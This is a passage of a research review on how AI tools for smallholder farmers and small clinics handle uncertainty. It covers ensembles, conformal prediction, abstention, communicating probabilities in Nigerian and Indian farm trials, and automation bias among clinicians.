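Suppose 100 farmers in a district ask a chatbot, in the same words, when to plant maize. The 60 in the valley should plant in mid-March, and the 40 on the hillside should plant two weeks earlier. If the chatbot gives everyone the same date, it can be right for at most 60 of them, however good the model is. It could give both dates and explain where each applies, but if the advice depended on six unknown facts with two possible answers each, it would have to cover 64 cases, too many for a phone call.

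Asking where the plot is would add 40 correct answers, raising the total from 60 to 100. Even if 15 farmers hung up rather than answer, 85 would get the right date. Reza and colleagues use the same principle to rank follow-up questions in their benchmark, which tests whether a model asks for the most useful missing fact instead of guessing. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes Krishi Sathi, an Indian chatbot that uses a short dialogue to establish the farmer's situation before it searches for an answer.

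Each extra question also means another wait. Farmer.Chat took nine seconds on average to reply, and most of the pilot services struggled to get spoken replies below five seconds. Until chatbots ask more questions, farmers can get better advice by stating their location, altitude, variety and previous crop at the start. But Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues found that people with little digital experience struggled to phrase questions the chatbot could understand, and some became frustrated and used it less.

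## Can a model tell when a case lies outside what it knows?

Software can usually detect a case that looks very different from its training data, but it often misses smaller differences that still cause errors. One method, conformal prediction, has a mathematical guarantee, but only if new cases resemble the ones used to set up the method, which an atypical site can't assume.

### Noise and missing knowledge

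*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome. If 30 percent of patients with identical records die, even a perfect model can only assign each of them a 30 percent risk. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for instance because the training data contained few similar patients. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not noise.

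A model's stated probability doesn't show how much data supports it. Suppose developers fit a risk score to patients aged 50 to 80, and find that the odds of death double with every ten years of age and reach 1 (a 50 percent risk) at 80. For a patient aged 100, the formula doubles the odds twice more and gives a risk of 80 percent. This looks more certain than the prediction for an 80-year-old, although the developers had no data on anyone that old. A doctor who sees only "80 percent" can't tell whether the developers had data on thousands of similar patients or none.

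Neural networks have the same problem. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) demonstrates it with five networks trained on the same simple dataset. The networks gave suitably uncertain probabilities where the outcomes were mixed, but they contradicted one another where data were lacking, and any single network could appear anywhere from unsure to certain there.

### Disagreement between models

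That contradiction is itself useful. An ensemble is a group of models that developers train for the same task, usually from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to diverge where they had little. For a yes-or-no outcome, if p is one model's probability and p̄ is the average across the models, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between models

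The first part estimates noise and the second measures disagreement among the models. If five models all give a risk of 50 percent, the total is 0.25 and all of it is noise. If they give 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, the average and the total are the same, but 0.08 of the 0.25 is disagreement. A tool that displays only the average would show 50 percent in both cases.

Some tests on medical scans are encouraging. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) compared one brain-tumour model with an ensemble of three. When the researchers corrupted the scans, disagreement within the ensemble rose, but the single model's confidence did not change. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* used a related method, running one model many times with random parts switched off. On scans from outside the training data, the model misclassified 2.1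 percent of pixels in the least uncertain third and 18.4 percent in the most uncertain third.

The results were worse for satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pre-trained image models on tasks such as classifying land cover, with simulated clouds and other disturbances. Ensembles did not prevent the models from becoming overconfident. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15 percent, yet a rule that withheld low-confidence answers would have withheld almost none. Another method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

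Ensembles also don't detect errors that all their members share. Five copies of the drought program used in Malawi would all have been set up for the same slow-maturing maize, so their agreement would have been falsely reassuring.

### Detecting unusual inputs

Another approach is to ignore the prediction and check whether the case itself resembles the training data. One way to do this is with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each record into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. It reconstructs records similar to its training data well, so a large error suggests an unusual case.

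*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 such detectors on intensive-care records from the eICU database and MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital. The table shows the autoencoder's results. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar record as more unusual than a random familiar one.

| Familiar records | Unfamiliar records | AUROC |
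|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 0.998 |
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.965 |
| One heart unit in MIMIC-IV | Other units in MIMIC-IV | 0.794 |
| Patients over 70 in MIMIC-IV | Younger patients in MIMIC-IV | 0.568 |
| Patients over 70 in eICU | Younger patients in eICU | 0.500 |

The detector almost always recognised records from a different database, perhaps partly because hospitals record data differently. But it did little or no better than guessing when patients differed from those in the training data only in age. A clinic with much older or younger patients might therefore get no warning.

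Choosing and setting up a detector is also difficult. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) tested 24 methods on medical images and found that the best ones for everyday photographs are often not the best for medicine. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, which covers 73 sites in eight countries, points out that setting the alarm threshold requires examples of both failures and successes from the site where the model will be used. A small site will have few examples of failures, especially if the model is good.

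Similarity scores can also help a site interpret a test of a tool. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, scored how closely patients in a Dutch heart registry resembled those in a model's development data. In some tests, the model did poorly overall but as well as expected on certain groups of patients, while in others it did acceptably overall but poorly on a particular group. A hospital with enough patients could use this method to decide which patients the tool suits.

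No check of inputs alone can detect concept shift. For instance, a blood oxygen level of 95 percent is an ordinary value, so a detector would not normally flag it in Nairobi, even though the altitude there changes what it means.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or a set of answers that should contain the truth a chosen share of the time, such as 90 percent. That share is the coverage. The method works with any model, and Melki, Bombrun and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction*, applied it to software that decides where to spray weedkiller. The procedure has five steps:

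1. Train the model, then leave it unchanged.
2. Collect n other cases with known outcomes, called calibration cases.
3. Give each calibration case a score for how wrong the model was. For a yield forecast, this can be the size of the error. For a diagnosis, it can be 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position r. Call it q.
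5. For a new case, include every answer whose score would be no higher than q.

The position is

r = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the error rate the user accepts. With 99 past harvests and an α of 0.1, r is 90. If the 90th smallest error was 0.6 tonnes per hectare and the new forecast is 2.5 tonnes, the range is 1.9 to 3.1 tonnes.

The range or set is guaranteed to contain the truth with a probability of at least 1 − α. This is because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model will produce wide ranges.

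The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to occur in any order. A new site breaks this assumption if the model tends to make larger errors there, because the new scores will rank near the top too often. Nearby fields can also break it because they tend to resemble one another, as *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026) warns.

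### A good average can hide a bad failure

Coverage of 90 percent is an average over all cases. Suppose that 97 percent of cases come from large farms, where coverage is 91 percent, and 3 percent come from small farms, where it is 58 percent:

0.97 × 91% + 0.03 × 58% = 90%

The developer can truthfully advertise 90 percent coverage, although the ranges miss the true yield on 42 percent of small farms.

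One remedy is to run the procedure separately for each group, so that small farms get a value of q based only on small farms. If cases are exchangeable within each group, the guarantee then holds for each group. The cost is that each group has fewer calibration cases. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, explain that the usual guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn. With the one set the developer actually has, coverage can be higher or lower, with a standard deviation of roughly

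√(α(1 − α) ÷ n)

With 50 local cases and a target of 90 percent, the standard deviation of the true coverage is about 4 percentage points, and the true coverage has an 11 percent chance of being below 85 percent. Using the 47th smallest score instead of the 46th would cut that chance to 5 percent but make the ranges wider. With 500 cases, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points.

With fewer than nine cases, a 90 percent guarantee requires an infinite range, because r, the rank of the score that sets the range, is larger than n, the number of cases. Developers can use the largest score they have instead, but *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) shows that average coverage is then n ÷ (n + 1), or 80 percent with four cases.

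Average coverage can also hide failure on the outcome that matters most. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths in intensive care using data from 82 eICU hospitals. For one model, the set of possible answers included the true outcome for 89.5 percent of all patients, but for only 16.1 percent of those who died. Fewer than 11 percent of patients died, so a tool could get close to 90 percent coverage by predicting survival for everyone. Calibrating separately by outcome and level of risk raised coverage of deaths to 90.8 percent, but the tool then gave the uninformative answer "survival or death" for 63.7 percent of patients.

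Pooling hospitals can hide errors as well. You et al. also calibrated separately for patients with and without a particular measurement on record. With a simple regression model, this brought coverage in the worse-off group 1.9 points closer to the target when they pooled patients from all the test hospitals, but only about 0.5 points closer within the average hospital. The pooled figure looked better mainly because coverage that was too low at some hospitals cancelled out coverage that was too high at others. The test also left out hospitals with fewer than 500 records.

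### Coverage at new hospitals and farms

Several teams have tested whether coverage holds in a new setting. Melki and colleagues calibrated their weed detector on one set of farms and tested it on ten others. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, moved kidney disease models from an Indian hospital to a small sample from Boston. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, moved a skin-lesion model from specialist images to smartphone photographs. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* moved a sepsis mortality model from the Boston hospital in MIMIC-IV to the hospitals in eICU.

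The table also shows how often each tool failed to settle on a single answer. For skin lesions, this is the share of cases that a separate confidence rule withheld.

| Tool | Coverage, original source | Coverage, new source | No single answer, original source | No single answer, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weed detector | 90% | 90% (78% to 94% by farm) | about 20% | 21% |
| Kidney disease, logistic regression | 80% | 24% | 7% | 0% |
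| Skin lesions | 90.4% | 84.2% | 67.6% | 88.5% |
| Deaths from sepsis | 89.5% | 88.2% | 29.4% | 38.6% |

The kidney model gave a single answer for each of the 97 Boston patients and was wrong about 76 percent of them. The study's four other models also had coverage below 25 percent in Boston. This was an extreme test, because seven of the 24 inputs were missing and 24 percent of patients had the disease, compared with 62.5 percent in the Indian data. Even so, a clinic that relied on the tool to flag uncertain cases would have had no reason to doubt its answers.

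The weed detector met its 90 percent coverage target on average, but its coverage on one farm was only 78 percent. A sprayer there would have missed 22 percent of the weeds instead of 10 percent, and the detector would still have given a single answer for 71 percent of the images. The farmer would have learned of the problem only by inspecting the field.

The sepsis model did much better. Its error rate stayed close to the 10 percent target in the new hospitals because it left more cases open. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* reports a similar success with lymphoma samples. An ordinary model misclassified 129 of 789 samples from a new source, and the conformal version marked 112 of those 129 as uncertain. But for pancreatic cancer, *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* reports coverage of about 85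 percent against a target of 95 percent, and the method with the highest coverage left no cases open.

Calibrating on cases from the new source can restore coverage. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* did this with 1,000 labelled images and reached 90.2 percent coverage against a target of 90. Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026), in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, also got close to the target by calibrating on known outcomes from the sepsis patients they were testing on. This was only a diagnostic check, since a hospital has no outcomes for future patients. Small clinics would need to collect their own past cases, and few could label 1,000 of them.

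### Language models' stated confidence

A chatbot can give a confidence level with its answer, but that level is often too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of general questions. The models' average confidence was 88 percent, but they were right 79 percent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones.

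In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given only the person's sex and current age. When the guess had to be within a year of the truth, the models estimated their chance of being right at 34 percent on average, but the real chance was about 10 percent. Across all versions of this test, models designed to reason step by step were well calibrated, with an average confidence of 53.5 percent and a success rate of 54.2 percent. The others averaged 66.5 percent confidence and 52.8 percent success. All 11 models are from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

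*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of models on questions about medical images. Every model was overconfident, and larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites other recent studies in which medical models rarely declined to answer when declining mattered clinically.

Comparable tests on farming questions are hard to find. In the example of the valley and the hillside, a chatbot that gives all 100 farmers the valley planting date should state 60 percent confidence, because it is right for only 60 of them. If it states 95 percent, it has not allowed for the missing altitude.

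### When nobody can take the declined cases

A tool can use any of these signals to abstain (give no answer) when its uncertainty is too high. An early example is COMPOSER, a sepsis model that Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. It labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of scoring them. Across two US academic medical centres, it did this for about 20 percent of predictions for patients without sepsis and 8 percent for patients with it. At the centre that supplied no training data, COMPOSER raised 78 to 86 percent fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network. But Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one.

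Tools may abstain more often at unfamiliar sites, which are also the sites most likely to lack specialists. Per 1,000 patients, the skin-lesion tool would have passed 676 to a specialist at the original source and 885 at the new one. At the higher rate, a clinic with no dermatologist would need to send most patients elsewhere. A low abstention rate doesn't prove that a tool is safe, as the kidney and satellite models show. *READY or Not* (2026) argues that an abstention rate alone can't show whether a tool is acceptable, because it doesn't reveal what happens to the declined cases.

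Suppose a tool answers 70 of 100 cases and gets 66 right. It declines the other 30, of which it would have got 21 right. The total number of correct answers then depends on how many of those 30 the person who takes over gets right.

| Who decides the 30 hard cases | Right out of 30 | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist | 27 | 93 |
| The tool, if it never abstains | 21 | 87 |
| A health worker with little training | 18 | 84 |

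Abstaining leads to six more correct decisions when a specialist is available, but results in three fewer when one isn't. Even without a specialist, the clinic might prefer abstention if the tool's errors are more dangerous than the health worker's, or if there is a safe alternative to guessing, such as repeating a test or phoning a hospital. Similarly, a farmer might try the advice on one strip of a field first.

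Abstention can also widen the gap between groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models tend to be more uncertain about people from groups with little training data, so those people get the tool's help less often. At an atypical clinic, most of the patients could belong to such groups.

Even a clinician who can take over may do worse after the tool abstains. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that clinicians missed more diagnoses when the AI withheld a prediction than when they worked without AI, possibly because some took the missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the disease.

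## How is uncertainty communicated, and what do farmers and clinicians do with it?

Most tools give a single answer with no sign of how far to trust it. Farmers who received ranges or probabilities seem to have used them, and in a Nigerian trial, information about price risk led farmers to invest more. Clinicians often follow wrong advice from AI, and neither explanations nor training has been enough to prevent this.

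### From a bare answer to a fuller one

The table pairs four typical outputs with fuller versions. The wording is illustrative, but the figures in the first two rows come from MetroHealth's sepsis results and the trial at Penda Health.

| What the user sees now | A fuller version |
|---|---|
| Sepsis score: 37 | Of every 100 patients here who score 35 or more, about 20 develop sepsis. |
| A red pop-up | Please check this. At 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, experts judged about 4 in 100 of these alerts unsafe or inappropriate. |
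| Apply 120 kg of nitrogen per hectare | Any rate from 100 to 140 kg should earn about the same. |
| Plant maize in mid-March | Mid-March in the valley, two weeks earlier on the hillside. Where is your plot? |

A farmer who can afford only 100 kg of nitrogen learns from the range that she will lose very little by applying that amount, and a nurse learns what a score of 37 means.

Counts of patients are also much easier to reason with than percentages. Few people can work out how many alerts are correct from a base rate, a sensitivity and a specificity, but more can do it if told that, among 1,000 patients, a tool flags 12 who have the condition and 98 who don't. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 doctors problems of this kind in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, and the doctors got 46 percent right with counts and 10 percent right with probabilities.

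### Price risk in a Nigerian trial

Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues, in *Digital Extension, Price Risk, and Farm Performance*, tested whether farmers act differently when fertiliser advice includes the risk that it won't pay. This appears to be the same trial of Nutrient Expert that Maertens and colleagues analysed. The researchers randomly assigned 99 villages, with 792 households, to three groups of equal size:

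- Farmers in the control group received the blanket fertiliser rate.
- Farmers in the one-price group received a rate for their own plot, advice on applying it, and the profit to expect at the current maize price.
- Farmers in the three-price group received all of this, plus the profit to expect at a low, middle and high price, based on eight or nine years of post-harvest records.

In 2017, the three prices were 6,625, 8,086 and 10,569 naira per 100 kg bag. If extra fertiliser cost 30,000 naira and added four bags to the harvest, the farmer would lose 3,500 naira at the low price but gain about 2,300 at the middle price and about 12,300 at the high one. A single expected profit would not show the possible loss.

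The next table compares both groups with the control group after two seasons of advice.

| Per hectare | One-price group | Three-price group |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrients applied | +3 kg (not significant) | +15 kg |
| Maize yield | +189 kg | +371 kg |
| Net revenue | +7,454 naira (not significant) | +20,827 naira |

The three-price group's gain in net revenue was about $69, or 14 percent. Its extra 15 kg of nutrients was an increase of about 15 percent. The paper also reports an increase of 26 kg, or 25 percent, but this seems to apply only to farmers who had been using less than the recommended rate. The differences in yield and revenue between the two advice groups are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in total nutrients is less certain.

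Showing farmers a price at which they might lose money therefore did not put them off fertiliser. But the range itself may not have made the difference, because the three-price group also received a different central estimate. Its middle price came from years of records, while the other group's price came from the market before planting. After two seasons, only the wealthier half of households had clearly increased their fertiliser use. The advice covered only the risk from prices, not from the weather or the tool's own errors.

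### Why India sent farmers probabilities

For farmers without irrigation, the riskiest planting decision is often whether to sow after the first rain. If they do and a dry spell follows, the crop may fail. In 2024, India's agriculture ministry sent 9.45 million farmers a nine-day range for the start of the monsoon, according to Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*. In 2025, the ministry sent about 38 million farmers weekly forecasts based partly on AI, this time with probabilities.

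Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* why they give farmers probabilities. A forecaster doesn't know each farmer's savings, seed or irrigation, so no single instruction can suit everyone. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a dry spell will follow the first rain, and that sowing now earns an extra 3,000 rupees if no dry spell comes. A farmer who would lose only 2,000 rupees' worth of seed in a dry spell should sow, because the average gain is 0.7 × 3,000 − 0.3 × 2,000 = 1,500 rupees. A farmer who would have to borrow to replant, and so would lose 12,000 rupees, should wait, because sowing now would lose 1,500 rupees on average.

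Probabilities are harder to fit into a text message. PxD's *Scaling Insights* reports that farmers consulted for the 2024 messages wanted precise dates, openness about past accuracy, and brevity. Giving a precise date conflicts with openness if the forecast is uncertain. For 2025, the team used focus groups to find wording that farmers understood. The forecast model gave a probability for each of the next four weeks, so a message could give, for example, a 15 percent chance that steady rain will start next week, 35 percent for the week after and 50 percent for later.

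### Testing the monsoon models on past seasons

Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, compared six AI weather models and one conventional model with rain-gauge records. They ran forecasts twice a week from May of each year, as a working service would, because starting each forecast shortly before the known arrival of the rains would have hidden false alarms. Developers had trained most of the AI models on data up to about 2018. The monsoon arrives only once a year, so the later years provided just six test cases, and the researchers added the years 1965 to 1978, from before the training data began.

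In central India, most models' forecasts up to 15 days ahead were about two days closer to the true date than the historical average. At 16 to 30 days, most did no better than that average. The models that gave probabilities were generally overconfident. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* reports that the two chosen models, Google's NeuralGCM and the European AIFS, consistently outperformed the others. But Masiwal and colleagues found that no model was best on every measure and in every region, and chose these two partly because they were fast and could run on live data.

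Beating the historical average is also too easy a test, because farmers know whether the rains have started. In one area studied by Aitken and colleagues, the historical record gives a 9 percent chance that the monsoon will begin in the week after 26 June. Their figures imply that only about 21.4 percent of the historical probability lies after that date, so if the monsoon has not begun by then, the chance for the coming week rises to 9 ÷ 21.4, or 42 percent. The researchers used this updated probability to represent what farmers already expect. The AI models alone did not reliably improve on it more than a week ahead.

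The researchers therefore blended the two AI models with the updated probabilities, using a statistical model that learned each source's weight at each lead time. They measured error with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). For 2000 to 2024, the blend's error was about 15 percent lower than that of farmers' expectations at one week ahead and slightly lower at four weeks. For 1965 to 1978, the improvement was smaller and extended only three weeks ahead. The blended probabilities were well calibrated in both periods.

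The 2025 monsoon was a hard test for the forecasts because it reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. The forecasts anticipated the pause, and their Brier score was about 20 percent better than that of the historical average. That score excludes forecasts sent after the rains had started. In seven areas, the rains came before any forecast went out.

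Each forecast also covered an area about 200 km across, so it could not show differences between neighbouring villages. The team sent no forecasts to places where the start of the rains varied widely within an area or where dry spells often followed it. Forecasts there were likely to mislead farmers.

### What Indian farmers did

In telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31 to 52 percent of farmers had adjusted their planting decisions, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. They mainly changed how they prepared land and when they sowed, including their choice of crops and supplies. One farmer in Madhya Pradesh told the University of Chicago team that he had switched to more profitable crops because the forecast made him confident the season would be long enough.

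These surveys can't show how many farmers would have changed their plans anyway. PxD's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India Kharif 2025* describes a comparison of 1,007 farmers who received calls and text messages with 1,051 who received only text messages. Because both groups got the forecast, this comparison measures what the calls add. AEA RCT Registry's *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* describes a trial in Odisha that tests whether access to voice forecasts changes farmers' decisions and measures how well they understand probabilities.

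Even a good trial could undervalue such forecasts if it measured only income. Aitken and colleagues give an example of a farmer who earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which happens one year in ten. Insurance would change these amounts to 81 and 16. With a forecast that identifies the risky years, the farmer buys insurance only in those years. Average income falls from 90 to 89.7, but the farmer never ends a year with nothing. Aitken and colleagues therefore prefer to measure whether farmers change their decisions. That is a fair measure only if the forecasts are calibrated and farmers understand them, since people also change their plans on bad advice.

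In May 2026, the India Meteorological Department (IMD) launched its own AI monsoon forecast model. Mukherjee (2026), in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, reports that it covers 3,196 blocks (local administrative areas) in 15 states and one union territory, and issues probabilistic forecasts every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead. Mukherjee also reports that a minister put its error margin at around four days. A farmer can't tell from that figure whether half of all forecasts fall within four days or nearly all of them do.

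Another IMD forecast showed the problem within weeks. The department separately predicts when the monsoon will reach Kerala, on India's southern tip, and that forecast also had a four-day margin. In 2026 the monsoon arrived about five days after the margin had ended, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026). *India's monsoon has hit a pause* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that by mid-June the rains had stalled again and national rainfall was 38 percent below normal. The season is therefore a demanding test of the new block forecasts, especially if IMD publishes the results for each block.

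### When AI gives clinicians wrong advice

Clinicians can reject bad advice, but at Penda they adopted at least part of the first tool's potentially harmful advice more often than not. Experiments with invented or past cases can measure more precisely how bad advice affects clinicians' decisions, because the researchers know the right answers and can deliberately make the AI's advice wrong.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Some of the AI predictions they were shown came from deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent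 of the time.

| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard model. Explanations reduced that harm by about 2 points, which could easily be chance. This matters for atypical sites because a model's errors there may also follow a pattern. For example, a clinic with mostly elderly patients would encounter the pneumonia model's mistake repeatedly.

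Clinicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who saw correct advice from a language model scored 85 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73 percent. All the doctors had the training, so the trial can't show whether training reduced the effect of the errors.

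Training can instead encourage clinicians to respond to alerts. At Penda, coaching and better software halved the share of visits in which clinicians left a red alert unresolved. This helps when the alert is right, but clinicians who respond to more alerts will also respond to more wrong ones.

Displaying a model's confidence might help if that confidence is low when the model is wrong. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict strangers' incomes with help from AI. Participants relied on the AI more when its displayed confidence was higher, but their decisions did not become more accurate overall. At an atypical site, displaying confidence could do harm. The kidney disease models from India would have displayed full confidence in their predictions for the Boston patients,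 most of which were wrong.

Withholding doubtful predictions has worked better. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour et al., 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Their accuracy was 66 percent without AI, 56 percent when they were shown wrong predictions, and 64 percent when the AI withheld those predictions. However, when predictions were withheld, clinicians missed more diagnoses than they did without AI. This approach too depends on the software correctly identifying its doubtful predictions.

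### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Developers sometimes object that ranges and probabilities will confuse people or make them ignore the advice. Probabilities can confuse people, as the doctors' trouble with percentages shows, but the remedy in that case was better wording. Aitken and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier research that people can interpret probabilities, but their understanding depends on phrasing and context, so forecasters need to test each message.

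Giving a numerical range around a figure seems to reduce trust only slightly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports this result from five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Vague verbal warnings that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more. A tool that displays "about 20 in 100, possibly 15 to 25" should therefore lose less trust than one that displays "results may vary".

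A forecast with no stated uncertainty may also lose more trust when it turns out wrong. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) tested this in *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* by asking volunteers to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a predicted temperature. These were short experiments with little at stake. The Nigerian trial is more relevant to smallholders, because farmers there spent their own money after seeing how badly the investment could turn out.

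### What a confidence figure leaves out

Suppose two clinics use the same tool, and each sees a risk of 20 percent for a patient. Researchers have followed hundreds of patients at clinics like the first, where about 20 in 100 of those with that score fell ill, but nobody has followed patients at clinics like the second. The screens look identical because the tool calculates risk from the patient's details, which don't include where the tool has been tested. Adding a range would not reveal the difference, since the range also comes from cases seen elsewhere.

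The second clinic needs to know how many sites took part in the test, what kind they were, how many patients had the outcome, and how results varied between sites. For Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, the relevant line for a small hospital would be "two critical access hospitals, 102 sepsis cases, after fine-tuning by the parent system". An independent rural hospital could tell from this that the test included hospitals of its size but none without a parent system, which it could not tell from the overall figure of 198,494 encounters.

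For farmers, a map could do the same job by marking the areas where the monsoon forecasts were more accurate than farmers' own expectations in past seasons, and the areas that the researchers had left out. A fertiliser tool could list the soils, crops and distances from market in its trials, so that a farmer with acid soil who lives a day's journey from the nearest shop would know that nobody had tested the advice on a farm like hers.

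This information, unlike a risk or a range, is the same for every case, and a nurse mid-shift has no time to read it. Whoever chooses the tool needs it most and should ask for it before the first case, regardless of what the law requires the seller to disclose.

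## How much can a small site learn from its own records?

A small clinic can usually tell from its own records whether a tool's predicted risks are far too high or too low overall. It can seldom tell whether they are too spread out or too close together, and it hardly ever has enough patients to rebuild the model. The best use of a few local cases is therefore to make a simple correction to a model built elsewhere, and that correction should be smaller when there are fewer cases.

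### A readmission score at two rural hospitals

The most direct evidence comes from a hospital network in Middle Tennessee with an urban academic centre and two hospitals in mainly rural areas. All three use the LACE+ index, which estimates the risk that a patient will die or return unexpectedly within 30 days of going home. In *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, Brown, Malin and Davis (2026) collected scores and readmissions from August 2021 to December 2024, then recalibrated the score on one year's records and tested it on the next year's.

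| | Urban centre | Larger rural hospital | Smaller rural hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Stays needed for recalibration | 14,244 | 16,461 | 15,299 |
| Stays available, average training year | 42,303 | 3,187 | 905 |
| Stays in the whole study period | 173,043 | 14,235 | 4,299 |

The score ranked patients best at one rural hospital and little better than chance at the other, smaller one. Recalibration can't fix the poor ranking because it doesn't change the order of the patients. The smaller hospital might therefore consider whether the score is worth using at all before considering calibration.

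Calibration was worse at both rural hospitals than at the urban centre when all three used a correction based on the urban centre's patients. Basing the correction on pooled records from all three hospitals made almost no difference, because the urban centre supplied 88 to 97 percent of the records each year.

When each rural hospital used only its own patients, calibration moved closer to the ideal but varied more. Brown and colleagues then tried oversampling, which means drawing the hospital's own records at random, with repeats, until the sample reaches the required size. This worked well at the larger rural hospital but not at the smaller one, where they suspect that so much repetition made the correction fit quirks of a few patients.

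A hospital can also wait for more patients. Over the whole study period, the larger rural hospital recorded 86 percent of the stays it needed, and the smaller one recorded 28 percent. At its 2024 rate of 1,584 stays a year, the smaller hospital would take almost ten years to collect enough.

### Where the required numbers come from

Brown and colleagues took their requirements from formulas in Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*. The user decides how much uncertainty is acceptable, and the formulas give the number of patients needed to stay within that limit, so there is no fixed point at which a sample becomes adequate.

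The simplest formula is for the ratio of observed events to the number the model predicted, which is ideally 1. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is easiest to calculate for the logarithm of this ratio:

standard error = √((1 − event rate) ÷ number of events)

If 10 percent of patients have the outcome, a clinic needs 3,461 patients for a 95 percent interval of about 0.9 to 1.1, but only 294 if it can accept a wider interval of 0.71 to 1.41.

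The calibration slope usually requires more patients than the ratio does. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients in hospital will deteriorate. Estimating its slope to within 0.15 either way takes 949 patients, and estimating it to within 0.1 takes 2,137. The researchers doubted the larger study would be worth the cost, because it would make the calibration curve only slightly more precise.

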